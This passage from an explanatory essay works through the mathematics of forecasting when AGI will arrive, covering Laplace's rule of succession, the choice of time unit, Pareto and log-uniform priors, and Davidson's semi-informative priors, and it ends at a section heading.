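The calculations so far treat each calendar year as one trial, but nothing about AI research makes a year a more natural unit than a month or a decade. Laplace's rule gives a different forecast for each unit, even though the record of failure is the same.

### Ten quiet years, counted two ways

To demonstrate the problem, Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Two seismologists, Ada and Byron, estimate the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the past decade as a single trial with no earthquake, so the rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade and a 2/3 chance of another quiet one. Byron treats each year as a trial, which gives the 11/21 calculated earlier, or 52 per cent. With months, the answer would be 121/241, or 50.2 per cent.

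Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they started from different priors. Laplace's prior gives success an even chance at the first trial, however long a trial lasts. Before looking at any records, Ada therefore gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. Byron gave a quiet first year 1/2, a quiet second year after it 2/3, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. Multiplied together, these give a quiet decade a probability of 1/11. By choosing a shorter unit, he assumed without noticing that earthquakes were frequent.

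To compare the two priors, we can express Ada's in terms of the annual chance p. A decade stays quiet with probability (1 − p)^10. Spreading belief evenly over that quantity gives p a density of 10(1 − p)^9, which is the beta prior with one virtual success and ten virtual failures. Ada's one virtual failure is therefore worth ten quiet years, and Byron's is worth one. In general, with trials of u years and T years on record without a success,

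chance of no success in the next t years = (T + u)/(T + u + t).

This gives 20/30 for Ada and 11/21 for Byron. The unit affects the forecast only through the length of the virtual failure.

Sevilla and Erdil describe Jonas Moss's suggestion to pick one natural time unit, use the uniform prior for that unit, and convert that prior when working in other units. The answers then agree, but somebody still has to decide which unit is natural.

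### How much the unit matters for AGI

At the start of the count T is zero, so the chance of AGI within the first t years is t/(t + u). Davidson gives this chance for the first ten years with trials of two years, one year and one month. The table below adds trials of one decade and one day, and the forecast for the ten years after 2026, when T is 70.

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
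|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |
| One day | 99.97% | 12.5% |

In 1956, the probability of AGI by 1966 would have been 50% with a time unit of a decade and nearly 100% with a unit of a month. Now the same choice changes the ten-year forecast by 1.4 percentage points, because seventy years of real failures outweigh a virtual failure of any reasonable length. Switching from years to months has the same effect as making the start date eleven months later.

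In a note to the edition on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson says that the unit makes a negligible difference once more than five trials have passed and more than five remain before the target date. This condition is too lenient for Laplace's own prior. Byron has ten past trials and ten remaining, and his answer still differs by two percentage points from the one for very short trials.

A commenter made a similar point in an online discussion of Davidson's report. Assuming no AGI before 2028, the commenter calculated a 10.4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 when counting in years and 10.2 per cent when counting in days. Both figures are slightly too high because the calculation keeps the chance per trial constant over the eight years. Laplace's rule gives 9.9 and 9.8 per cent. The commenter concluded that the unit stops mattering after a while and was tempted to keep Laplace's prior.

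Davidson agreed about the arithmetic, but observed that the unit stops mattering only after so much time that, under Laplace's prior, AGI would very probably have arrived already. The prior probability of T years of failure is u/(T + u), which is small exactly when the unit u is small compared with T. Davidson also thought the very different forecasts for the early years showed that the rule is flawed in general, because it gives the first trial an even chance of success whether a trial lasts a day or thirty years.

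His own solution is to set the length of a trial and its first-trial probability together. A forecaster might decide, for example, that AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the first 20 years of effort. With one virtual success, this implies 180 years of virtual failure, because 20/(180 + 20) is 10 per cent. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 for trials of a year and 1/2,161 for trials of a month. Both give a probability of 10/260, or 3.8 per cent, for the decade after 2026. The forecast no longer depends on the time unit, but the forecaster must judge how hard AGI is.

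This works only for what Davidson calls trivial changes, which cut the same quantity into larger or smaller pieces. Counting years of researchers' work instead of calendar years changes the quantity, because a recent year then contains far more trials than 1957 did.

### Letting the trials shrink to zero

Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule that a forecaster could apply without such a judgement. Following an idea of Eric Neyman's, they divide the T years on record into N trials and let N grow. Each trial lasts T/N years, so the next t years contain Nt/T trials, and Laplace's rule gives

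chance of no success = (N + 1)/(N + 1 + Nt/T) = (1 + 1/N)/(1 + 1/N + t/T).

As N increases, 1/N disappears and the expression approaches 1/(1 + t/T), which is

T/(T + t).

This is the time-invariant rule, in which T and t can be in any unit as long as both use the same one. The chance of another quiet decade in the earthquake region is 10/20, or one half. As of the end of 2026, the chance that AGI arrives is 1/71 during 2027, 10/80 by the end of 2036 and 74/144, or 51 per cent, by the end of 2100. The median wait is 70 years instead of 71. None of these forecasts differs from the yearly version by more than 0.4 percentage points.

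This change makes the forecast at the start even stranger. Shrinking the trials removes the virtual failure, so when T is zero the rule gives immediate success a probability of 1. One week into the search for AGI, it would have given a 98 per cent chance of success within the following year. Sevilla and Erdil therefore warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period.

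They also derive T/(T + t) from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to patterns a short computer program can generate. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones for ever, where a zero stands for a failure. A standard way of writing k in binary gives such a program a weight of roughly 1/k². The total weight of all programs with k above N is then about 1/N, so after N failures the chance of at least M more is about N/(N + M).

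This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The calculation leaves out the program that prints zeros forever, and Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that including it would make the observer increasingly confident that success will never come. The weight of 1/k² also depends on how the program encodes k. An encoding that uses fewer bits for large numbers would give more weight to long runs of failure and so lengthen the forecast.

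### A rate in place of a series of trials

The other way to remove the time unit is to replace the trials with a Poisson process, in which events can happen at any moment, at a constant average rate of λ a year. If λ is known, the chance of no event in T years is e^(−λT). When λ is small, λ is almost equal to the annual chance p.

Laplace's uniform prior over trials of u years is the same as a prior on λ with density u × e^(−uλ), whose average is 1/u, so choosing a trial length also means assuming an expected rate. Ada therefore began by expecting one earthquake every ten years, and Byron expected one a year. With monthly trials, the expected rate would be twelve a year. As u shrinks towards zero, the density becomes flatter, and in the limit all intervals of rates of equal width have the same weight.

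A flat density is one member of a family in which the prior is proportional to λ^(a − 1). After T years without an event, the posterior is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−λT).

The area under this curve is Γ(a)/T^a, where Γ(a) is a number that depends only on a. To find the chance that the next t years also pass without an event, we average e^(−λt) over the posterior. This amounts to replacing T with T + t in the area and dividing by the original area:

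(Γ(a)/(T + t)^a) ÷ (Γ(a)/T^a) = (T/(T + t))^a.

When a = 1, this is the time-invariant rule. For other values of a, it is the approximation from the previous section, (n/(n + t))^a, which is now exact. In both cases, a is still the number of virtual successes.

The unit has no effect for any value of a. If μ is the rate per month, then λ is 12μ, and rewriting the prior in terms of μ only multiplies it by 12^a. That constant appears in both areas and cancels. Independence from the time unit therefore leaves a completely open, and a has a large effect on the forecast at the end of 2026:

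| a | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2100 | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 23% | 76% | 29 years |
| 1 | 1.4% | 12.5% | 51% | 70 years |
| ½ | 0.7% | 6.5% | 30% | 210 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 7% | about 72,000 years |

The choice between decades and months matters very little compared with this. If the observation period T is fixed in advance, Jeffreys' method gives a = ½, because the Fisher information about λ is T/λ and its square root is proportional to λ^(−½).

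Sevilla and Erdil arrive at a = 1 less directly. They require the prior density to stay exactly the same under a change of unit, which is stricter than necessary because a constant factor in the prior doesn't affect the forecast. Only 1/λ meets this requirement. That prior has a = 0 and gives AGI no chance after a record with no successes, so they add one virtual success. They admit that this makes low rates unlikely by assumption, and that the rule will be too optimistic where there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also criticise Davidson for not justifying his number of virtual successes more rigorously, although their own value of one is no easier to derive from the problem.

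### The Pareto distribution

Let X be the total time from the start of AI research to AGI. Someone who knows that X is greater than T, and who uses the formula above, gives it a chance of (T/x)^a of exceeding any later time x. This is a Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe how incomes are spread. Its two parameters are the minimum, here T, and the exponent a. The chance that X is less than twice the minimum is 1 − (1/2)^a. (Davidson's report prints this as 1 − a/2, which is correct only if a is 1.)

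If the number of virtual successes equals a and the first-trial probability is chosen to match, yearly trials give the same forecast as a Pareto distribution when a is 1 and an extremely close one otherwise. For example, with a = ½, a minimum of one year and the two forecasts matched for the second year, the chance of AGI in the third year, if it has not arrived earlier, is 18.4 per cent under the Pareto distribution and 18.5 per cent under yearly trials. Davidson compared the two in a simulation and reported that these conditions made them identical.

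A Pareto distribution has no built-in time scale, so if the chance of success in the next 20 years is one half after 20 years of failure, it must also be one half for the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Davidson finds this reasonable late in a search, when the long record of failure has become the main reason for doubt. He rejects it near the beginning, because it also makes success in the second year, after one year of failure, as likely as success in the 30 years that follow 30 years of failure. Anyone in 1957 already had reason to think that AGI would take more than two years. He therefore thinks the unit-free formula describes the tail of the distribution well but not its start.

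### Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast

Fallenstein and Mennen's 2013 Pareto forecast is for "taxiing", the point when it becomes clear how much work remains, rather than for AGI itself. Davidson explains the advantage of forecasting such a point. If an event has visible precursors and they are absent, we can rule it out for the near future, whatever a count of failures suggests. For example, we know without Laplace's rule that people will not colonise Mars next year, but it is harder to rule out that next year will bring clear signs of when they will.

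Fallenstein and Mennen give three arguments for the Pareto distribution: dimensional analysis, a connection with stable distributions, and Laplace's rule with an unknown rate. The last is the Poisson calculation above.

A probability has no units, but a length of time does. If the forecaster knows only the T years already elapsed, dimensional analysis therefore implies that the chance of waiting until some later time can depend only on the ratio of that time to T. Let G(r) be the chance that the total time grows by a factor of r without success. Doubling twice is the same as quadrupling, so G(4) must equal G(2) × G(2), and in general G(rs) must equal G(r) × G(s). The only steadily falling functions with this property have the form 1/r^a, which gives the Pareto distribution. This argument needs no Poisson process and no prior, but it does not determine the exponent a. It fails if the forecaster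 knows another relevant length of time, such as how long ambitious research projects usually take.

A stable distribution keeps its shape when independent quantities that follow it are added together. The normal distribution is the best-known example. All the others have a long tail that falls off as a power, like the Pareto distribution. These others arise as the limit of sums of many independent quantities that occasionally take enormous values. If the path to taxiing consists of many steps, and a few of them might take enormously longer than the rest, the total time would have such a tail. But if the length of each step varies only moderately, the total approaches a normal distribution, so the argument for a long tail depends on what one already believes about the steps.

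According to Open Philanthropy's notes to Davidson's report, Fallenstein and Mennen favour the continuous limit of Laplace's rule, which means a = 1. An AI-generated abstract of their paper says that, if taxiing has not yet begun, there is a 13 per cent chance that it begins within 30 years and a 20 per cent chance that it begins between 40 and 90 years from now. Counting from 1956 to 2013 gives T = 57, which reproduces the 20 per cent figure (57/97 − 57/147) but gives a 34 per cent chance (30/87) for the first 30 years. A 13 per cent chance would cover only the next eight or nine years. No other start date reconciles the two figures, because the first requires a record of about 200 years and the second one of roughly 40 to 85. The abstract therefore probably gives the wrong period for the 13 per cent chance.

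Fallenstein and Mennen stress that their evidence is weak but, as MIRI quotes them, argue that a Pareto distribution justifies much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. With 70 years on record and a = 1, the median further wait is 70 years and the chance of success within ten years is 12.5 per cent. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 25 years puts that chance at 0.8 per cent. Davidson also credits them with the objection that a normal distribution's tail falls so steeply that, once the expected date has passed, each additional year of failure makes success in the next year more likely. He thinks nobody should be growing more confident of success after 500 years of sustained and unsuccessful effort.

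## Log-uniform priors and the bounds they need

A flat prior on the yearly rate λ gives rates between 1/100 and 1/10 ten times as much weight as rates between 1/1,000 and 1/100, because the first range is ten times as wide. A forecaster who doesn't know even roughly how hard AGI is might prefer to give both ranges the same weight. A log-uniform prior, which is flat on a logarithmic scale, gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight.

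Physicists who search for rare events have the same problem. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* gives proton decay and gravitational waves as cases where nobody believes in a flat prior on the rate and uncertainty may amount to indifference over several orders of magnitude. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* recommends checking a prior by calculating the median it implies for the unknown chance. In its example the median is 0.013, which a physicist looking for a rare process would be embarrassed to report. For AGI, Laplace's prior gives a median of 0.0097 after 70 failures, so anyone who uses it should be willing to bet at even odds that the true annual chance is above about 1%.

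Forecasters can apply a log-uniform prior to the rate of AGI's arrival or directly to its arrival time. Either way, they need a bound that they cannot derive from the record of failures.

### Equal weight for every order of magnitude of the rate

The log-uniform prior on a rate is the 1/λ prior that Sevilla and Erdil get by requiring the density to stay the same under a change of unit. Let f(λ) be the prior density for the rate per year. Someone who counts in months uses the monthly rate μ, which is λ/12. Converting the yearly density to months gives 12 × f(12μ). Someone equally ignorant who had started in months would have used f(μ). For the two to agree under every conversion factor c, and not only 12, we need

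c × f(cμ) = f(μ).

Setting μ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density must be proportional to 1/λ. The weight between two rates is then the natural logarithm of their ratio, or about 2.3 for every factor of ten. Muller (1980) credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes with showing that complete ignorance about such a rate corresponds to one definite prior, which most earlier writers had denied.

This prior gives AGI no chance because there are infinitely many factors of ten between any rate and zero. Seventy years of failure multiply the density by e^(−70λ). This removes almost all the weight on rates above 1/10 per year, but at 1/10,000 the factor is 0.993, and it approaches 1 as the rate falls. Each lower factor of ten therefore keeps nearly all of its weight of 2.3, so the total is infinite. Rates high enough to matter in any finite period have a negligible share of that total, as under Haldane's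 prior.

### Adding a virtual success

A real success would multiply the density by λ and make its total finite. With S successes in T years, the chance of no further success in the next t years is (T/(T + t))^S, which equals 1 if S is zero. Adding Sevilla and Erdil's virtual success raises the exponent from zero to one, which gives T/(T + t).

Adding a virtual success only to records with no successes is inconsistent, because a record with one real success also gives T/(T + t). A region with one earthquake in seventy years would get the same forecast as a region with none. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding the virtual success to every record instead, and they accept that this makes the forecasts as aggressive as Laplace's.

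They don't follow this advice in their own example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Using only the latest earthquake, seven years earlier, they add a virtual success and find a 52 per cent chance of another within seven and a half years. Using the latest three, they start the clock at the first, count the other two, and leave out the virtual success. The chance of no earthquake in the next seven and a half years is then (12/19.5)², or 38 per cent. With the virtual success it would be 23 per cent.

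For AGI, adding a virtual success has another drawback. It multiplies the 1/λ prior by λ, and the resulting flat prior no longer weights orders of magnitude equally, which was the reason for choosing 1/λ.

### Setting a lowest rate

A forecaster can keep the equal weighting by excluding all rates below some floor m. To find the chance of no success in the next t years, we average e^(−λt) over the posterior, as before:

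∫ e^(−λ(T+t))/λ dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λT)/λ dλ = E(m(T + t))/E(mT),

where both integrals run from m upwards and E(x) is the exponential integral, the area under e^(−u)/u from x to infinity. Most mathematical software includes it. For T = 70, t = 10 and a floor of 1/1,000 a year, the result is E(0.08)/E(0.07) = 2.027/2.151, or 94.2 per cent. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 5.8 per cent.

| Lowest rate per year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2100 |
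|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1.9% | 17% | 71% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 30% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 16% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 8% |

The prior doesn't need an upper bound on the rate, because the failures have made high rates implausible. The lower bound matters because each tenfold reduction below 1/1,000 adds another 2.3 to the total weight but almost nothing to the chance of early success. Seventy failures in a row give little help in choosing this bound, since they are almost as probable at a rate of 1/1,000 as at 1/10,000.

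A log-uniform prior can still need a lower bound after a success has been observed. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, estimated the rate at which life begins on planets like the young Earth. Life's early appearance here may be only weak evidence that it begins easily, because intelligent observers may need billions of years to evolve. If they do, they could only find themselves on a planet where life began early. Among such planets, an early start is about equally probable for all low rates, so it cannot rule out the lowest ones. Spiegel and Turner tried a log-uniform prior that ran from one origin of life per trillion years to one per million years. On optimistic assumptions about the dates, there was still a 12 per cent chance that the rate was below one per billion years, and a smaller lower bound would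 have raised that figure.

Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, considered a far wider range. If intelligence requires many conditions at once, the chance P that it evolves at a suitable site could be extremely small. Lacki spreads belief evenly over ln(1 − ln P), for values of P from 1 down to 10^(−10^122). About 0.7 per cent of the weight then lies above 1/1,000, whereas a log-uniform prior over the same range would put only three parts in 10^122 there, so evidence can still shift Lacki's prior. Like the log-uniform prior, it needs a floor, because ln(1 − ln P) grows without limit as P approaches zero. Used for the annual chance of AGI with the same floor, it would give a chance of less than 0.01 per cent that AGI arrives in the next ten years.

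### A log-uniform prior on the arrival time

The alternative is to do without a rate and spread belief over the arrival time itself. Let X be the number of years from 1956 to AGI, and suppose that AGI will certainly arrive within B years. If X is log-uniform, its density is proportional to 1/x, and the probability that it lies between two times is proportional to the logarithm of their ratio. After T years without AGI, only the times from T to B remain possible, so

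chance of AGI in the next t years = ln((T + t)/T)/ln(B/T).

The earliest possible time drops out of the formula once it has passed. For the ten years after 2026, the numerator is ln(80/70), or 0.134, and the forecast depends on B:

- with B at 200 years, or 2156, it is 0.134/1.050, or 12.7 per cent;
- with B at 1,000 years, it is 0.134/2.659, or 5.0 per cent;
- with B at 10,000 years, it is 0.134/4.962, or 2.7 per cent.

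Raising B lowers the forecast towards zero, just as lowering the floor on the rate does. The forecasts for B = 1,000 and B = 10,000 are close to those for floors of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, since a rate of 1/1,000 means an average wait of 1,000 years.

With a floor on the rate, the annual chance of AGI keeps falling towards the floor as failures accumulate, whereas with a latest arrival time B, it eventually rises because the remaining probability has to fit into fewer and fewer years. In the second case, the annual chance after x years without AGI is roughly 1/(x × ln(B/x)), which is lowest when x is B/e, or about 37 per cent of B.

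| Years without AGI | Laplace's rule | B = 200 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.39% | 1.35% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 1.44% | 0.43% |
| 150 | 0.66% | 2.3% | 0.35% |
| 190 | 0.52% | 10.2% | 0.32% |

If the upper bound B is 200 years, the annual chance of AGI falls until around 2030, then rises until AGI is certain in 2156. If B is 1,000 years, the chance falls until about 2324. A forecaster who picks 200 years merely because it is a round number will therefore give about the same annual chance as Laplace's rule for 2027, but a chance twenty times as high after 190 years without AGI.

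### What could justify a bound

A latest arrival time is a strong claim, and it is easy to confuse with a limit on how long anyone can keep trying. Spiegel and Turner's model has the second kind of limit, because a planet that is still lifeless when it stops being habitable stays lifeless. The end of civilisation, or of all funding for AI, would likewise stop AGI research without producing a success, so it is a reason to give some probability to AGI never arriving and cannot serve as B.

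Davidson warns that an arbitrary end-point for a uniform distribution leads to arbitrary annual chances of AGI. He would use such a distribution only with a date by which AGI will almost certainly exist. His warning applies equally to log-uniform distributions. He regards the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, which is a reason to doubt that AGI is impossible but doesn't give a date by which it will exist.

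A forecaster who cannot choose a single B can average over several. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to B values of 200, 1,000 and 10,000 years and took one year as the earliest possible time. The three priors assigned probabilities of 20, 38 and 54 per cent to 70 years without AGI, so their weights are now 18, 34 and 48 per cent, and the combined probability of AGI in the next ten years is 5.3 per cent. The forecaster still has to choose which values of B to include. Jaynes held that the user of any probability calculation is responsible for including all the relevant information, and that the mathematics cannot show whether the user has done so.

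### Training compute between a brain and evolution

Davidson's own log-uniform prior, from 2021, covers the computation needed to train the first AGI, and he took its bounds from biology. He measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). His colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that matching the brain takes about 10^15 FLOP per second. Davidson assumed that developers would have to run a system that size for at least two weeks, or about a million seconds, to find its faults, which puts the lower bound at 10^21 FLOP. The upper bound is 10^41 FLOP, another colleague's estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Evolution produced general intelligence, so one might think that developers with as much computation would very probably produce it too.

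According to Open Philanthropy's notes to the report, the bounds are twenty orders of magnitude apart. Davidson set aside 20 per cent of the probability for the possibility that AGI needs more than 10^41 FLOP, which left 4 per cent for each order of magnitude. The largest training run by 2020, that of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP without producing AGI. He counted this as ruling out 2.7 orders of magnitude, which raised the probability for each remaining one to about 4.5 per cent.

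He then assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, which adds two orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train. If the most expensive run by 2036 cost $100 million, the total increase in computation would be 3.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI would be 15 per cent. If it cost $100 billion, the increase would be 6.3 orders of magnitude and the chance 28 per cent, though the report's main text gives 29.

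The conditional chance of AGI rises as compute approaches the upper bound, just as it rises when a forecast has a latest date. After a run of 10^26 FLOP without AGI, the next order of magnitude would have a 5 per cent chance of producing it, and after 10^40 FLOP the chance would be 17 per cent. Without the 20 per cent set aside, the chance in the last order of magnitude would be 100 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the upper bound. With a bound of 10^35 FLOP and everything else the same, the forecasts for 2036 would be 22 and 43 per cent. Davidson calls the biological hypotheses highly speculative and doesn't literally believe them. He considers the log-uniform prior suitable only for someone who thinks that 10^41 FLOP would very probably be enough for AGI. In a related model that gives only an even chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP, his forecasts were 13 and 22 per cent.

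Spending has already exceeded Davidson's lower, conservative assumption, which was that the largest training run would cost no more than $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Davidson's higher assumption is $100 billion. If the largest run by 2036 costs $1 billion, the same calculation gives a 19 per cent chance of AGI by then, rising to 24 per cent if it costs $10 billion.

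## The fifty per cent chance given to the first year

With calendar years as trials, Laplace's prior gives AGI an even chance of arriving in 1957 and a 91 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 1966. Jeffreys' prior gives 82 per cent for the same ten years. Davidson considers these high early probabilities the main fault in applying the rule to AGI. In 1956 nobody knew how to build AGI, and it was common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. An uninformative prior leaves that knowledge out, and so treats AGI as equally likely to be built or not built in the first year.

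The uniform prior also implied a 99 per cent chance that p was above 1 per cent a year, so anyone who held it in 1956 should have bet at 99 to 1 that AGI was the kind of goal that takes less than a century on average.

### Adding virtual failures

Davidson's repair is to keep Laplace's one virtual success and add more virtual failures. For a first-trial probability of 1/M, the prior needs one success among M virtual observations, and so M − 1 virtual failures. After n real failures,

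annual chance = 1/(M + n),

chance of AGI within t years = t/(M − 1 + n + t).

Laplace's rule sets M at 2, while Davidson's central value is 300. With M at 300, the chance of AGI as of the end of 2026 is 1/370 for the next year and 10/379, or 2.6 per cent, for the next ten. Under the same prior, the median wait counted from 1956 was 299 years, and the probability that p, the annual chance of AGI, exceeds 1 per cent was 5 per cent, compared with 99 per cent under Laplace's rule.

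Davidson's later post on the rule's limitations gives the annual chance as 1/(N + M + 2), where N is the number of failed years. This doesn't quite fit the post's definition of M as the inverse of the first-trial probability. If M is 50, the first-year chance should be 1/50, but the formula gives 1/52. A footnote in the post defines M in terms of the beta prior, and that definition leads to 1/(N + M), as above. The slip hardly matters when M is large, but with Laplace's value of 2 the post's formula would start at 1/4 instead of 1/2.

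### Why the failures have not corrected it

Seventy years of failure have reduced the effect of a bad starting point but not removed it. Each failure adds one to the denominator of the annual chance, whatever the denominator was at the start. Someone who began at 1/2 is now at 1/72, and someone who began at 1/300 is now at 1/370. The first person's estimate was 150 times the second's in 1956 and is still about five times as high. After 300 failures it would be about twice as high.

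The failures reduced the weight on high values of p but had little effect on the relative weights of low ones. Under the uniform prior, p was initially five times as likely to lie between 1/200 and 1/100 as below 1/1,000, because the first range is five times as wide. Seventy failures would be unsurprising for values of p in either range, so they reduced that ratio only from five to three. Under the prior with M = 300, the higher range was less likely than the lower one from the start.

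According to Davidson, with an uninformative prior, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. A lower first-trial probability also reflects a reason that was already available in 1956, which is that such projects usually take a long time.

The table shows how the forecast depends on the first-trial probability, with one virtual success and a count that starts after 1956. The second column contains the figures from Davidson's report, which are based on 64 failures. The other columns are based on 70.

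| First-trial probability | By end of 2036, seen from end of 2020 | Chance in 2027 | By end of 2036, seen from end of 2026 | By end of 2100, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 1/72 | 12.3% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 1/120 | 7.8% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 1/170 | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/200 | 5.7% | 1/270 | 3.6% | 22% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 1/370 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 1/570 | 1.7% | 12% |
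| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1/1,070 | 0.9% | 6.5% |

At the top of the table, cutting the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/50 lowers the latest forecast for 2036 by only about a third, because the real failures outnumber the virtual ones. Near the bottom, the virtual failures far outnumber the real ones, so halving the first-trial probability nearly halves the forecast. The record of failure has therefore had little influence on the most sceptical forecasts. For example, a starting probability of 1/1,000 has fallen only to 1/1,070.

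Davidson chose his values by comparing AGI with other goals and developments. His most relevant comparison is with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, allows for the failures that such a list omits, and arrives at a 25 per cent chance within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. From the historical frequency of technologies that transformed work and society he gets an upper limit of 1/130. Figures from the research group AI Impacts on how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open suggest about 1/170, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He also sets a rough upper limit of 1/100, because higher values, applied to everything that scientists are now trying to build, would predict too many transformative technologies per decade.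 He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and says it would be hard to justify anything above 1/50 or below 1/3,000. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI's guide gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 per cent, but that is his forecast for 2036. The first-trial probability is a third of 1 per cent.)

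### How well each prior predicted the failures

If a prior has one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/M, the probability of n failures in a row is (M − 1)/(M − 1 + n). For 70 failures, this is 59 per cent with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 81 per cent with 1/300 and 93 per cent with 1/1,000. The corresponding figures are 1.4 per cent under Laplace's prior and 6.7 per cent under Jeffreys'.

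A forecaster unsure which prior to use can adjust the weight on each by these probabilities, as in the earlier comparison of Laplace's prior with Jeffreys'. Davidson shows that without this adjustment, the forecaster will get two different probabilities for the same event, depending on the order of the calculation.

Someone who trusted Laplace's prior and the 1/300 prior equally in 1956 should now put 98 per cent of the weight on the 1/300 prior. Laplace's prior therefore has almost no influence on the combined annual chance of AGI, which is about 1/346.

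The record of failures is much less useful for choosing among low first-trial probabilities. It favours 1/1,000 over 1/300 by a factor of only 1.15, which a slight initial preference for 1/300 would outweigh. When Davidson gave 1/100 and 1/1,000 equal initial weights, the failures up to the end of 2020 shifted the weights to 39 and 61 per cent, which lowered the forecast for 2036 only from 5.2 to 4.4 per cent. The failures are strong evidence against a first-trial probability of one half, but they do not rule out any part of his preferred range.

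### Replies in Laplace's defence

The founders of the field were very optimistic. In their proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, they wrote that ten selected scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of its problems in a single summer. But an advance on one problem is far less than AGI, and nothing in the proposal implies a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year. In an online discussion of his report, Davidson accepted the founders' optimism as some reason for a higher first-trial probability, though not one as high as one half. Allowing for that optimism would also have little effect on a forecast made now. If someone in 1956 had given Laplace's prior nine-tenths of the weight out of respect for the founders, and the 1/300 prior the rest, then after 70 failures Laplace's prior would have only 14 per cent of the weight, and the combined annual chance would be about 1/237.

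Another defence is that a long enough record of failure outweighs any prior. This is true when n is much larger than M, and Davidson accepts Laplace's rule as approximately right for things that have already lasted much longer than anyone expected. AGI is not yet such a case. If someone's first-trial probability was 1/300, their annual chance will not come within 10 per cent of Laplace's until there have been almost 3,000 failures. After 70 failures, it is that close only if their first-trial probability was at least about 1/9.

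The commenter whose calculation for 2028 appeared earlier argued that Laplace's prior gives sensible answers anyway. It gave about a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, close to Davidson's overall estimate of 8 per cent. However, the 10 per cent assumed no AGI before 2028, whereas the 8 per cent assumed only that there was none by the end of 2020. On the commenter's assumption, Davidson's estimate falls to about 4 per cent. His overall estimate is also higher because it includes other ways of counting trials. When he counted only calendar years, his central estimate was 4 per cent even without that adjustment.

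The same commenter suspected Davidson of counting the failures twice. We may think of AGI as highly ambitious only because decades of work have not produced it, in which case a low first-trial probability already reflects the failures that the formula then counts again. Davidson replied that a machine able to automate nearly all labour would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too low. If a first-trial probability of 1/300 already took full account of all 70 failures, the present annual chance should be 1/300 instead of 1/370, which is 23 per cent higher. If the first-trial probability were 1/100, the chance should be 1/100 instead of 1/170, which is 70 per cent higher. Both corrected figures are still below Laplace's 1/72.

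In the Issawiki entry on the argument, Issa Rice disagrees with Davidson about what someone with very little information should think. Davidson had ridiculed Laplace's rule with the example of a new building. It has stood for a month, so by the rule it will probably stand for about another month. Rice replies that we should use what we know about other buildings, but that for someone who had never seen one, the estimate would be reasonable though wrong, since any other method would do just as badly with so little data. This is a fair defence of the rule for an observer with no relevant experience. It doesn't help much with AGI, because people in 1956 had seen plenty of research projects, even if none had aimed at AGI. Rice and Davidson agree that experience of similar cases should count, but they disagree about whether any research project is similar enough to AGI.

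A commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's guide rejects the idea of a first trial because no clear-cut event corresponds to it and no sensible probability can be assigned to it. The criticism has some force if the first-trial probability is read literally as the chance of success in 1957. But a forecaster can choose M without thinking about 1957, by asking how likely AGI was within the first 50 or 100 years. A 25 per cent chance in 100 years gives M = 300, and a 50 per cent chance in 100 years gives M = 101. The commenter also denies that the first trial has any bearing on later ones. This is an objection to the assumption of a constant chance, and it applies equally to Laplace's rule.

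The best argument for keeping one half may be that it leaves the forecaster no choice of prior. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, the 2020 talk mentioned earlier, Buck Shlegeris defends the rule as a way of limiting how foolish a forecast can be, as when people announce a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war within three years without asking how those years differ from all the previous ones. An audience member objected that one can get any answer by changing the prior. Once M is free, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 can be anything from zero to 12.3 per cent. A fixed rule prevents this, but here the rule is known to err on the high side. Even the highest first-trial probability that Davidson thinks anyone could easily justify, 1/50, gives only 7.8 per cent.

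### The philosopher's stone

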